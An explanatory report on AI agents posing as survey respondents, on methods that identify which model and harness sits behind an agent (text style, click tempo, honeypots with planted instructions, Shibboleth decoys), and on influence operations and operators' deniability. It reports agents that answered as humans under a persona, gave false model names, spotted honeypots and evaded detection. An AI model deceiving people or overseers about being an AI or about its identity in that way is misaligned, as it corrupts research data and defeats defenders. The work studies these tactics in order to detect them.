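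A few synthetic respondents can change the leader in a close poll. In a poll of 1,600 people, a two-point lead is 32 people, so 33 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 synthetic respondents could have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. This shows how fragile close polls are, since 33 dishonest people would have the same effect, but it doesn't show how easily an operator could get synthetic respondents into a poll. Westwood notes that the operator would need accounts and the panel would have to select them. He thinks polls that recruit people by home address are probably immune.

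Synthetic respondents can also distort an experiment without being told to. Westwood repeated a study of whether Americans are more willing to attack a country that is not a democracy. The personas identified the study's purpose in more than 84% of trials. Support for an attack was 57% when the target was not a democracy and 23% when it was. That gap of 34 points compares with nine points among people in an earlier study. Careless human answers usually make a real difference look smaller, but these answers would make it look larger, and a researcher who expected the difference might not suspect a problem.

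### What the answers reveal

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested whether software could recognise simulated respondents from their written answers. Their benchmark, ASURRE, contains human answers to three surveys from before 2020. They also had language models polish some of these answers, write new answers from the question alone, and complete whole surveys as agents, each imitating one real respondent.

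General text detectors did well only in the simplest case, answers written from the question alone, where the best detector for each survey had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. On polished answers, the best detector for each survey had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74. Against the persona agents, the average was 0.61 even when the researchers picked the best detector for each test.

The agents were easier to recognise from a complete set of answers. In one survey, they typically answered ten written questions, while people answered two. Their answers also varied less in length, their shortest answers were longer, and they kept slightly closer to the wording of the question. Wang and colleagues call these four traits behavioural, although none of them involves typing or mouse data. Their detector compares a respondent with five known humans on each trait, scales each difference by how much those five people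 vary, and uses the largest scaled difference as the score.

This raised the average AUROC by 0.14, to 0.75. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new detector caught 15.5% of agents, compared with 4.5% for the best existing ones. If 1% of respondents were agents, only about 14% of the respondents it flagged would be agents. The average AUROC fell to 0.66 when the agents' instructions targeted several of the traits at once. The method also needs a survey with several questions that require written answers. It can help a researcher choose which responses to inspect, but it is much too weak to justify refusing to pay a respondent.

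### How respondents fill in the form

For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin paid 250 Americans in the summer of 2025 to complete a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes as well as their answers. They flagged respondents who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to using AI. A single copy or paste is poor evidence of AI use, since people do this for many reasons. In a pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something.

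In the standard version of the survey, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk for suspected AI use, though they could not confirm who had used it. Across the versions that allowed pasting, 67% of flagged respondents passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Current models answer that question correctly, so many of the flagged respondents may have had a model write their text and then carelessly clicked through the rest themselves.

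In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also ran three commercial agents through the survey 270 times. Gemini refused every time. Claude and Perplexity together completed 63 surveys and disclosed using AI in 61. Claude also refused all 30 times when the survey included a request to answer without AI. When the prompt told the agents to avoid detection, they completed only 9 of 90 surveys. Claude and Perplexity were also detectable from their keystroke records because, as in the FP-Agent experiment, neither produced ordinary keystrokes.

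Westwood's agent disclosed that it was AI far less often than the agents Xu and Malkin tested. When a question asked people to type one number and language models another, it gave the human answer every time. Westwood's prompt had assigned it a human persona, whereas Xu and Malkin mostly gave commercial products a short request. Asking respondents whether they are AI takes almost no effort and catches someone who hands a survey to an ordinary assistant, but it won't catch an operator who has prepared a persona.

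Such an operator doesn't need a large model. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three downloadable models with 7 or 8 billion parameters through a test survey 600 times. The models passed the attention checks on the text and image pages in every completed survey. Panda and colleagues partly attribute this success to the code of web forms, which labels each field and lists the permitted answers, so the agent knows which action each question requires. Most of the remaining failures were errors in planning the next step or choosing an answer.

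Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents 40 times each on a survey about AI that 3,242 people had also taken. They report failure rates for 16 checks. Every agent failed at least one, but no single check caught all nine agents.

| Agent | Running cost per survey | A check that caught it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Three downloadable models with open-source software | Electricity only | An instruction hidden in the page |
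| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o with the same software | $0.04 and $0.60 | The same hidden instruction |
| Browser Use and Manus | $0.05 and $1.81 | reCAPTCHA, Google's bot check |
| Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent | $0.50 each | A record of attempts to paste |

The survey paid people £0.75, so running Manus would have cost more than it earned. The downloadable models cost almost nothing to run for anyone who already owned a suitable computer, which weakens the argument that expense will keep agents out of surveys.

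Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. This seems to contradict the ASURRE results, but Rilla and colleagues measured how far each agent's average answer lay from the human average, and averages can differ clearly even when many individual answers overlap. They also had thousands of human answers to the same questions, which a general text detector lacks. Their agents did not imitate particular respondents.

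A check with moving images did better than most at telling people from AI agents. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. In one check, respondents watch a short video and type the four numbers that appear in it, as described on the Survey Data Quality Lab's *data quality hub*. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17% of agents in 240 runs.

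If 100 of 10,000 respondents were agents, excluding everyone who failed would remove 83 agents and 198 people. Only about 30% of those excluded would be agents, but agents' share of the sample would fall from 1% to 0.17%. A researcher may accept that trade if the check doesn't exclude a particular group, such as people with poor eyesight. The advantage may not last, since Westwood reports that his system could already handle video checks.

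### How many responses are affected

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, and colleagues looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) applied a different set of tests on seven platforms. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues observed AI use directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 survey responses and other submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

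| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Submissions with help from ChatGPT (Sehgal and colleagues) | 1% on Prolific |
| Respondents with signs of AI use (Xu and Malkin) | 8% on Prolific, 84% on MTurk |
| Respondents flagged as agents (Gordon and colleagues) | 11–16% on MTurk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| Respondents who failed tests for AI (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding*) | 6–41%, depending on the platform |

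Much of the disagreement comes from counting people in some estimates and responses in others. Among the workers whom Sehgal and colleagues observed, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of their submissions. Westwood cites an earlier survey in which 34% of Prolific respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. That is a share of people, so the share of affected responses could be much smaller.

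Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use AI for some answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that operate in a panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only an agent completing a survey, and that joining a panel is much harder because the company checks devices and tracks accounts over time. Gordon co-wrote the reply and another co-author used to advise Prolific, but the distinction holds regardless of their interests. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, but he writes in his paper that he withheld only the scripts that submit answers and published the rest.

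People sometimes fail tests meant to detect AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding*, 2.4% of people tested in person failed. If people online failed at the same rate and the tests caught every agent, about 3.7% of respondents on the platform with a 6% failure rate would be agents. The true share would be higher if the tests missed some agents. But people may be less careful at home than under observation, which would make it lower.

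The low figures from Gordon and colleagues are uncertain as well. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by agents in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. The false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so all the flags could be false alarms on platforms where the detector flagged 1% or fewer. It might also miss kinds of agent that were not in the trial. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool. Prolific also funded the study and sells access to the panel that performed well.

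Even the flagged MTurk respondents were probably not language models. Their answers showed poor comprehension and little consistency, which fits older scripts, while the AI chatbots that Gordon and colleagues tested did better than people on nearly all measures. Another team had suggested that unusual response times in its Prolific data were a sign of bots. After the reply *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, the team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that these response times were not enough to show that bots were present.

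Sehgal and colleagues provide the best estimate of partial AI help on Prolific, about 1% of submissions. They could not see workers' activity on other AI services, which most of these workers also used, so the true figure may be higher. It may also be lower, because they studied only frequent ChatGPT users, who may rely on AI more than the average worker. The estimate is of little use for judging other platforms or fully automated respondents.

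Whether 1% matters depends on how the affected answers differ from the rest. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI help in 10% of responses would shrink an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which is the drop expected if the assisted answers showed no effect. By the same calculation, AI help in 1% of responses would shrink it to 0.396, a negligible loss. But if 1% of a poll's respondents, 16 out of 1,600, all followed one operator's instructions, they could reverse a lead of just under one percentage point.

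### What panels can change

Panels give workers little reason to avoid AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was available. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not check.

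The same data suggest that a small group of workers is a more promising target. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and excluding them would have reduced the assisted share of submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A panel could look for these workers by combining weak evidence from many surveys, much as pooling posts helps to identify a social media account. Celebi and colleagues propose that individual researchers do something similar by recruiting widely for a short study, then inviting only the reliable participants to the main one.

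Identity checks, like personhood credentials, limit how many accounts one operator can run but don't show who answers the next survey. Prolific, for example, says it requires participants to record a new live video selfie from time to time, which it compares with their identity document. Westwood suggests recruiting by postal address or from voter lists when accuracy matters most, because preparing an agent for a single invitation is hardly worth the effort.

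## Whether one machine can be told from another

A company that finds an intruder on its servers wants to know whether the intruder is a person, a script or an agent. If it is an agent, the company may also want to know which model and harness the attacker used. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Say Shibboleth* that defenders could then follow particular models across attacks and test their defences against the same software. In July 2026, Unit 42, an investigation team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model (DeepSeek) and harness (Hermes Agent) used in one campaign from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Most defenders see only the requests and commands that reach their own systems, so they have to infer the model and harness from those.

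### Recognising a model by its text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

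To find out which traits distinguished the models, the researchers removed or rewrote parts of the text and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
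| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The signal is mostly in word choice, since the classifier hardly needed word order. GPT-4o used "certainly" and "overall" more often, for example, while Claude more often used "according to the text". GPT-4o also tended to explain at length, while Claude kept to the main points. This difference in content may be why paraphrasing or translating the text did not hide its source. But the classifiers tested on rewritten text had also been trained on text rewritten in the same way, so a defender who didn't expect rewriting would probably do worse.

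Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished between four sizes of the same Qwen model with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

Accuracy is also much lower when models edit a person's text. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic revise 2,000 scientific abstracts from 2022. Similar classifiers could usually separate two models with 80% to 90% accuracy, but only about 60% when choosing among four. These results are lower than Sun and colleagues' partly because an edited abstract keeps much of its author's wording and has no headings or opening phrases.

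Geng and colleagues also suspect that models are becoming more alike. With a detailed editing prompt, one classifier's four-way accuracy was 78.6% for older models and 63.0% for newer ones. But the newer models' versions shared more words with the original abstracts, so these models may have changed the text less and left less of their own style to detect.

### Recognising a model by its actions

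A browsing agent may write very little, but its clicks, scrolls and pauses can help identify the model behind it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, which answered questions on Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon through the same harness. A script recorded their actions and the time between them, and a classifier used these records to identify the model. Its average F1 was 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The study's headline figure of 96% applies only to the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one task.

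The most useful clue was tempo, meaning how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. Random delays sharply reduced accuracy, but a classifier retrained on delayed recordings regained most of the lost accuracy by relying more on what the agents did. The classifier also needed a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

The fingerprint did not carry over to another harness. For six of the models, a classifier trained and tested on the same harness had an F1 of about 0.8. Tested on the other harness, it scored between 0.10 and 0.21, roughly what guessing would give. Training on both harnesses raised F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. A website therefore needs examples of each model in each harness. Examples from its own pages are preferable, because a classifier trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored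 0.30 or less.

Kang and colleagues recognised all six agents in their laboratory test, but they identified products, not models. Three of the products, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran on the same model, so the differences between them came from their harnesses. The commercial agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nearly identical connection details, and a classifier that used only those details never identified Google's agent. Mouse movements and key presses did separate the three. Each of these commercial products combines its own model with its own harness, so the test can't show whether the model or the harness made the difference. FP-Agent, the detector of browsing agents, doesn't answer this question either.

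Someone who can give an agent tasks has better ways to identify the model behind it. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that uses three pairs of programming tasks to reveal how the model checks its work, recovers from failures and deals with a test that contradicts the instructions. For agents that claim a false identity, *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a test in which they copy ambiguous strings and the tester observes how they repair the resulting errors. These methods suit a customer who suspects that a service runs a cheaper model than it advertises, but they are of little use against an intruding agent, because it takes instructions from someone else.

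### The LLM Agent Honeypot

A defender can still control what an intruder finds. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. Reworr and Volkov adapted this old technique in late 2024 to look for agents (*LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2025). Their servers appeared vulnerable and displayed text containing planted instructions addressed to any language model that read it.

The first test was whether the intruder responded to these instructions. An ordinary script cannot follow a request written in English, but both agents and people can, so the researchers also measured how quickly the intruder replied. In their trials, agents based on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not have distinguished agents from ordinary scripts, most of which were just as fast.

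In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible agents. One of the eight typically replied in 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds and may well have been a person. The count of eight is a poor measure of how common agents were, because with so many attempts, a false positive rate of one in a million would produce about eight detections even if there were no agents. The count also excludes every agent that ignored the planted instructions.

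Newer agents are more suspicious of such instructions. Pasquini and colleagues planted a widely known type, which asks agents to report their model, on a server that five models attacked 30 times in total. None gave its real name. In the 21 attacks where nothing else had exposed the server as a decoy, every agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 the agent then called the server a honeypot or trap. The agents still answered the request 27 times, with blank messages or false names. Such an answer could separate an agent from a script, but by then the agent may have warned its operator.

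Reply times have also become harder to interpret. In one session that Pasquini and colleagues recorded, the model Kimi K3 took three to nine seconds over most steps, well above the old limit of 1.7 seconds. In one of those steps it wrote about 60 words in nine seconds, far faster than anyone types. A defender could compare reply time with reply length, but a person can paste a model's text just as quickly.

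### Shibboleth

Shibboleth, a system built by Pasquini and colleagues, works without planted instructions. Its decoys offer something an intruder wants, such as login details, but release it only in return for informative input, such as a written justification for a change. Many real companies require such justifications, so the request looks ordinary. The name comes from a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of the word "shibboleth" revealed where they came from.

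The researchers express how informative a required input is as

δ = average of TV(A, B) over all pairs of configurations A and B

where a configuration is one model in one harness, and TV is the total variation distance between the inputs that the two configurations supply. If every agent supplies the same input, δ is 0. If a single input is enough to tell any two configurations apart, δ is 1. Pressing a button has a δ close to 0, while a paragraph of free text can have a much higher one. Nobody can calculate δ exactly for a real decoy, so the researchers had one set of agents design decoys and revise them after simulated attacks by others.

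Shibboleth uses two kinds of evidence to identify the model. Some decoys require the intruder's software to state which model it runs, as if this were a normal part of connecting. Agents stated their true model in 89% of attacks, although in 25% they also gave a false name, such as a placeholder or a retired model. When there is no credible name, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the right model out of 15. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

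| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stated name | 84–90% |
| Writing style | 36–54% |
| Stated name, or style if there is no credible name | 90–92% |

Most of the success therefore comes from agents that give their own name. Style adds a few points and is much less reliable alone, partly because an intruder writes only a few short texts. But when the researchers tested the style classifier on a harness missing from its training data, its accuracy fell by only three or four points, whereas the fingerprints that Lugoloobi and colleagues took from clicks and pauses became almost useless.

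Pasquini and colleagues also instructed six models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92% of attacks. The accuracy of stated names fell from 95% to 8%, while the style classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%. The combined method also dropped to 8%, because it accepted any credible name. After the researchers made it ignore names for which it had no writing samples, it was right 79% of the time.

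These results are probably optimistic. The style classifier had already seen every model, harness and task in this test. In the main experiment, it was right only 51% to 54% of the time on the same decoy. All the false names also belonged to models outside the 15.

An agent's writing reveals little about its harness, so the researchers built a separate decoy to identify the harness. It records how the harness treats secrets in a program's output, how long it waits for a slow command and whether it runs several commands at once. These behaviors come from the harness's code, so the model has little influence on them. The decoy correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of attacks. Its best result, 96% for Anthropic's Claude Code, is hard to interpret because that harness ran with only one model.

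An earlier method, Trace, identifies models from the commands an agent runs on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it had to choose among only seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario. All these methods also need the intruder to stay. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt contained clues about them and 19% of the time when it didn't.

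### Simulated employees in security data

Security researchers sometimes create simulated people themselves. Software that looks for employees who steal data or sabotage systems has to be trained on records of office work, which companies rarely share. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore used agents to simulate the staff of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, each with 20 people. The agents had roles, personalities and memories, and they held meetings, emailed one another and edited documents for a simulated month. Some also carried out one of 15 kinds of attack during that time.

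Five security experts rated samples of the resulting logs for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The simulated logs scored 4.20 on average, and logs from a competition between student teams scored 4.25. CERT, an older and widely used artificial dataset, scored 1.78, mainly because its emails are meaningless combinations of words.

The human logs were a weak basis for comparison. The students competed around the clock, unlike office workers, and the dataset's creators had masked names and other details, which made many messages hard to follow. The experts saw only 100 entries from each dataset, all of them logins, emails, web visits or file operations. A single entry can look convincing even if a month of entries would not, and software often finds differences that human judges miss.

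Yu and colleagues found one such difference when they changed the model. Agents running on DeepSeek often worked until midnight, which agents running on OpenAI's and Google's models did not. The DeepSeek agents apparently worked late because they kept revising documents without agreeing that they were finished. An investigator might therefore be able to tell from the working hours both that the staff was simulated and which model was behind it.

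Four threat detectors also did worse on the simulated logs, with F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.82, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 on the CERT data. When trained on CERT, three of the four flagged everything in the new logs as an attack. These results show that the two artificial datasets differ greatly, but they don't show how well a detector trained on either would work in a real company.

### Unlisted, altered and mixed models

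Most of these classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of models, so they give a wrong answer when the right model is not on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's texts to ChatGPT. If 30% of intruders used unlisted models and a classifier were 90% accurate on the rest, it would name the right model for only 63% of all intruders, and no one could tell from its answers which ones.

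A classifier can instead label unfamiliar behaviour as unknown, but Lugoloobi and colleagues found this difficult. For most models, the AUROC for separating an unlisted model from the listed ones was above 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was on the list, had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the four tasks when it was not. Identification also got worse as the list grew, with the average F1 falling from about 0.97 with two candidates to between 0.74 and 0.78 with 14.

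Identifying an agent by the name it states does not require a list of known models. In a first small trial on the internet, Shibboleth recorded an attack by an agent that appeared to be DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, and the researchers had tested neither. But when an attack is real, nobody outside the attacker's operation can check whether the agent gave its true name.

An operator who downloads a model can train it further, which can change its fingerprint. Sun and colleagues trained two different models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained one copy of Qwen on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. The style of a text may therefore show whose answers a model was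 trained on but give little evidence of which model it originally was.

A single agent may also use several models. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* points out that a service can route requests to different models, so one record can mix their behaviour. A classifier that names only one model will then be at best partly right. Shibboleth's main tests used one model per attack, so its 90% accuracy does not cover agents that use several.

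### From the model to its user

Even a correct match identifies only the product, which many unrelated operators may use. A fingerprint can still help link attacks, but it helps less when the combination of model and harness is common.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that two intrusions have the same operator, and assumes that an operator always uses the same software. If both intrusions show a combination of software that 30% of intruders use, the chance rises only to about 3%. If just 1% of intruders use it, the chance rises to about 50%. An unusual private model could therefore be strong evidence if the investigator can recognise it and knows how rare it is. A popular model is weak evidence even if the investigator is certain of the identification, and tracing the operator then requires other records, such as accounts, payments and infrastructure.

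## What deniability a misuser gains

Operators have plausible deniability when the available evidence does not rule out an innocent account of what they did. Simulated personas can provide some, because many unrelated people use the same models and because a campaign with few employees has few people who might talk to journalists. But an accused operator still has to offer an innocent account. Four are likely:

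- These are real people.
- This was research or simulation.
- These agents are not ours.
- The agent acted on its own.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued in 2019 that the existence of deepfakes lets liars dismiss genuine recordings. Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and Ruipérez-Valiente (2023), in *LLM-Powered Agent-based Framework for Misinformation and Disinformation Research*, warned that simulators built for research could also serve real campaigns. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of live agents, treats responsibility for the harm that agents cause as unresolved. The division into four denials is an analytical aid, not a legal scheme, and an operator may try more than one.

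### "These are real people"

The obvious way to test a claim that personas are real people is to look for the people. Model Republic (2026), a newsletter, investigated Acutus, an anonymous news site that had published 94 articles in less than four months. A text detector labelled an email from one of its reporters, "Michael Chen", as fully AI-generated. A real reporter can have a model write an email, so that result alone proves little. But the site also named no editors and gave its articles no bylines, and the newsletter concluded that Chen almost certainly did not exist. Acutus could refute that conclusion by producing Chen and some record of his earlier work.

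A real name doesn't prove that the person is involved either, and in one case asking the people named was a better test than any detector. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, which ChatGPT users in Russia promoted. Its website listed well-known academics. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that the site had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. The site also presented an Australian professor of food science as an expert on migration. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the list included at least three of the council's own current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

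The denial can also be literally true but misleading. North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at American companies under false identities, with a real person at the keyboard. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one after four video interviews. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. The application photo was an AI-altered stock picture. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such workers depended on Claude for their technical work and even for professional messages.

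Checking that a person is present would not stop these workers, because they are real people who lie about their names, their locations and often their skills. Physical and financial records are more useful. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for her part in one such scheme. She kept employers' laptops in her home, which made the workers appear to be in the United States. The Justice Department said the scheme affected 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. The charges were fraud, identity theft and money laundering, so it did not matter how much of the work a model had done.

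Inventing a person is not generally a crime, and many people have good reasons to use a pseudonym. The law mostly intervenes when a false identity serves a further deception. For example, US consumer rules have banned product reviews by people who do not exist since October 2024. Even proof that a person runs every account would not help a misuser on a platform that bans coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

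### "This was research or simulation"

Researchers do build populations of fake social media users. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues propose a simulated network in which some agents spread disinformation and others react, while researchers test countermeasures such as fact-checking. The researchers would know who was behind every attack and why, which they rarely know on a real platform. The article illustrates the idea with conversations that GPT-4 wrote from manual prompts, not with a working system.

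A deceptive operator could use the same software. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues warn that someone could connect the simulated users to real social networks, or use the simulation to find out which attack would most influence a vote. Such testing would be hard to discover because nothing appears in public until the operator has chosen a message. Its usefulness would depend on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones, which is still uncertain.

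Newer simulators are designed to be indistinguishable from people. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a way to train a model to write replies that are hard to tell from a real user's, and recommends watermarks and detectors as safeguards. Rewarding the model for similarity to the real reply helped it cover the same content, but did not necessarily make its replies harder to distinguish. This fits Pagan and colleagues' finding that the least detectable draft was seldom the closest in meaning.

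The tools and documents that accompany a model are better evidence of its purpose than the model itself. A simulator that stays in a laboratory does not need purchased accounts or software that logs in to several platforms. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes operators who asked ChatGPT for such login code. A field experiment might need these tools too, but it should also have a written plan and ethical approval that predate the first post, a fixed end date and a procedure for informing participants. IntelEye, which describes its work with purchased accounts as defensive research, could support that claim with such documents.

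Even genuine research is not a complete defence. The University of Zurich team had ethical approval, yet Reddit still announced legal demands. The EU's AI Act exempts research on AI systems before they reach the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

### "These agents are not ours"

To defeat this denial, an investigator has to connect the personas to an operator, and detecting them is only the first step. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that a machine wrote a set of posts. The table shows how that confidence changes as the accusation becomes more specific.

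| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Probability of the whole chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| A machine wrote the posts | 95% | 95% |
| One operator runs all the accounts | 90% | 86% |
| It is the operator named in the accusation | 80% | 68% |
| That operator intended the deception | 80% | 55% |

The full accusation is only 55% likely to be correct, even though each step looks fairly reliable. A perfect detector would increase that to just 58%, while raising confidence in the named operator from 80% to 99% would increase it to 68%.

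The figures are illustrative, and real evidence seldom affects only one step. A message in which an employee tells a client about the fake accounts could support every step in the chain. If several steps depend on one forged document, they all fail.

The certainty required depends on who is deciding. A platform that bans coordination only needs to show that the accounts share an operator, and can remove them without identifying that operator. In the United States, a civil claim generally has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is far more than 55% certainty.

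Hiring a contractor makes a denial more believable. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian activity that looked like the work of a marketing company, which leaves open who the client was. A business that orders a fraud cannot escape liability simply by paying someone else to commit it, but governments can avoid responsibility more easily. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and supplying rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything they did, because that would have required effective control of the operations in question. By analogy, proof that a ministry paid a company to run personas might not make the state legally responsible for each campaign.

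### How operators have been traced

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one campaign from Russia and another from Iran, and shows how far an AI provider can disrupt such operations.

The Russian operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center through an invented leader, "Mia Clark". Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. Real people in Latin America produced most of its original content, apparently without knowing that their employer was Russian. A text detector could therefore have correctly labelled much of this content as human-written, and an identity check would have found real employees.

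The operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT, so OpenAI could see what they told their superiors. They mostly wrote in Russian and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, adds that the reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals. OpenAI inferred from this that the group probably controlled the centre rather than just working for it or observing it. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write such reports, and made most of their campaign material without it. The disinformation researcher Darren Linvill said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the operators had used AI to save work and that it "helped get them caught".

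According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI warned that the operators took credit, in reports to their bosses, for events they had nothing to do with. One report claimed that they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet did report one such event, and a Polish article about it prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

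The news stories confirm the event and the reaction, but not that the operators caused them. The evidence that the group controlled the centre is stronger, because an employee who wanted to boast would have less reason to invent a pay scale than a success. OpenAI rated the campaign in the fifth of six categories on the Breakout Scale and had not previously disrupted an operation at that level.

OpenAI did not name a sponsor. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, reportedly a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That is a good reason to investigate Politology, but a competitor or contractor might have asked the same questions.

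The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, which were mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft pitches to editors. An editor received a pitch from one apparent freelancer, but OpenAI could see that the same group of accounts was writing as all seven. The Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to a count cited by NPR, and has since removed their author pages. The community section of the American site Daily Kos bans "Pretending to be someone you're not", but one persona's posts were still online there when NPR reported on them.

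The evidence for a shared operator is strong, but the operator remains unknown. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial campaign for hire but could not identify the company behind it.

A provider also needs context from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that many requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, may be innocent or abusive depending on the circumstances. A platform can sometimes supply that context. OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam network, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), began with a lead from WhatsApp. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but it could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

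### When no provider can see the prompts

An operator who runs a downloaded model sends no prompts to a provider. If the Russian group had used a downloaded model for all its work, OpenAI would have seen none of it, and the centre would have looked the same to its employees and readers. An operator may also divide the work, as the "Stop News" group did when it made videos with other companies' AI tools, so that each provider sees only part of it.

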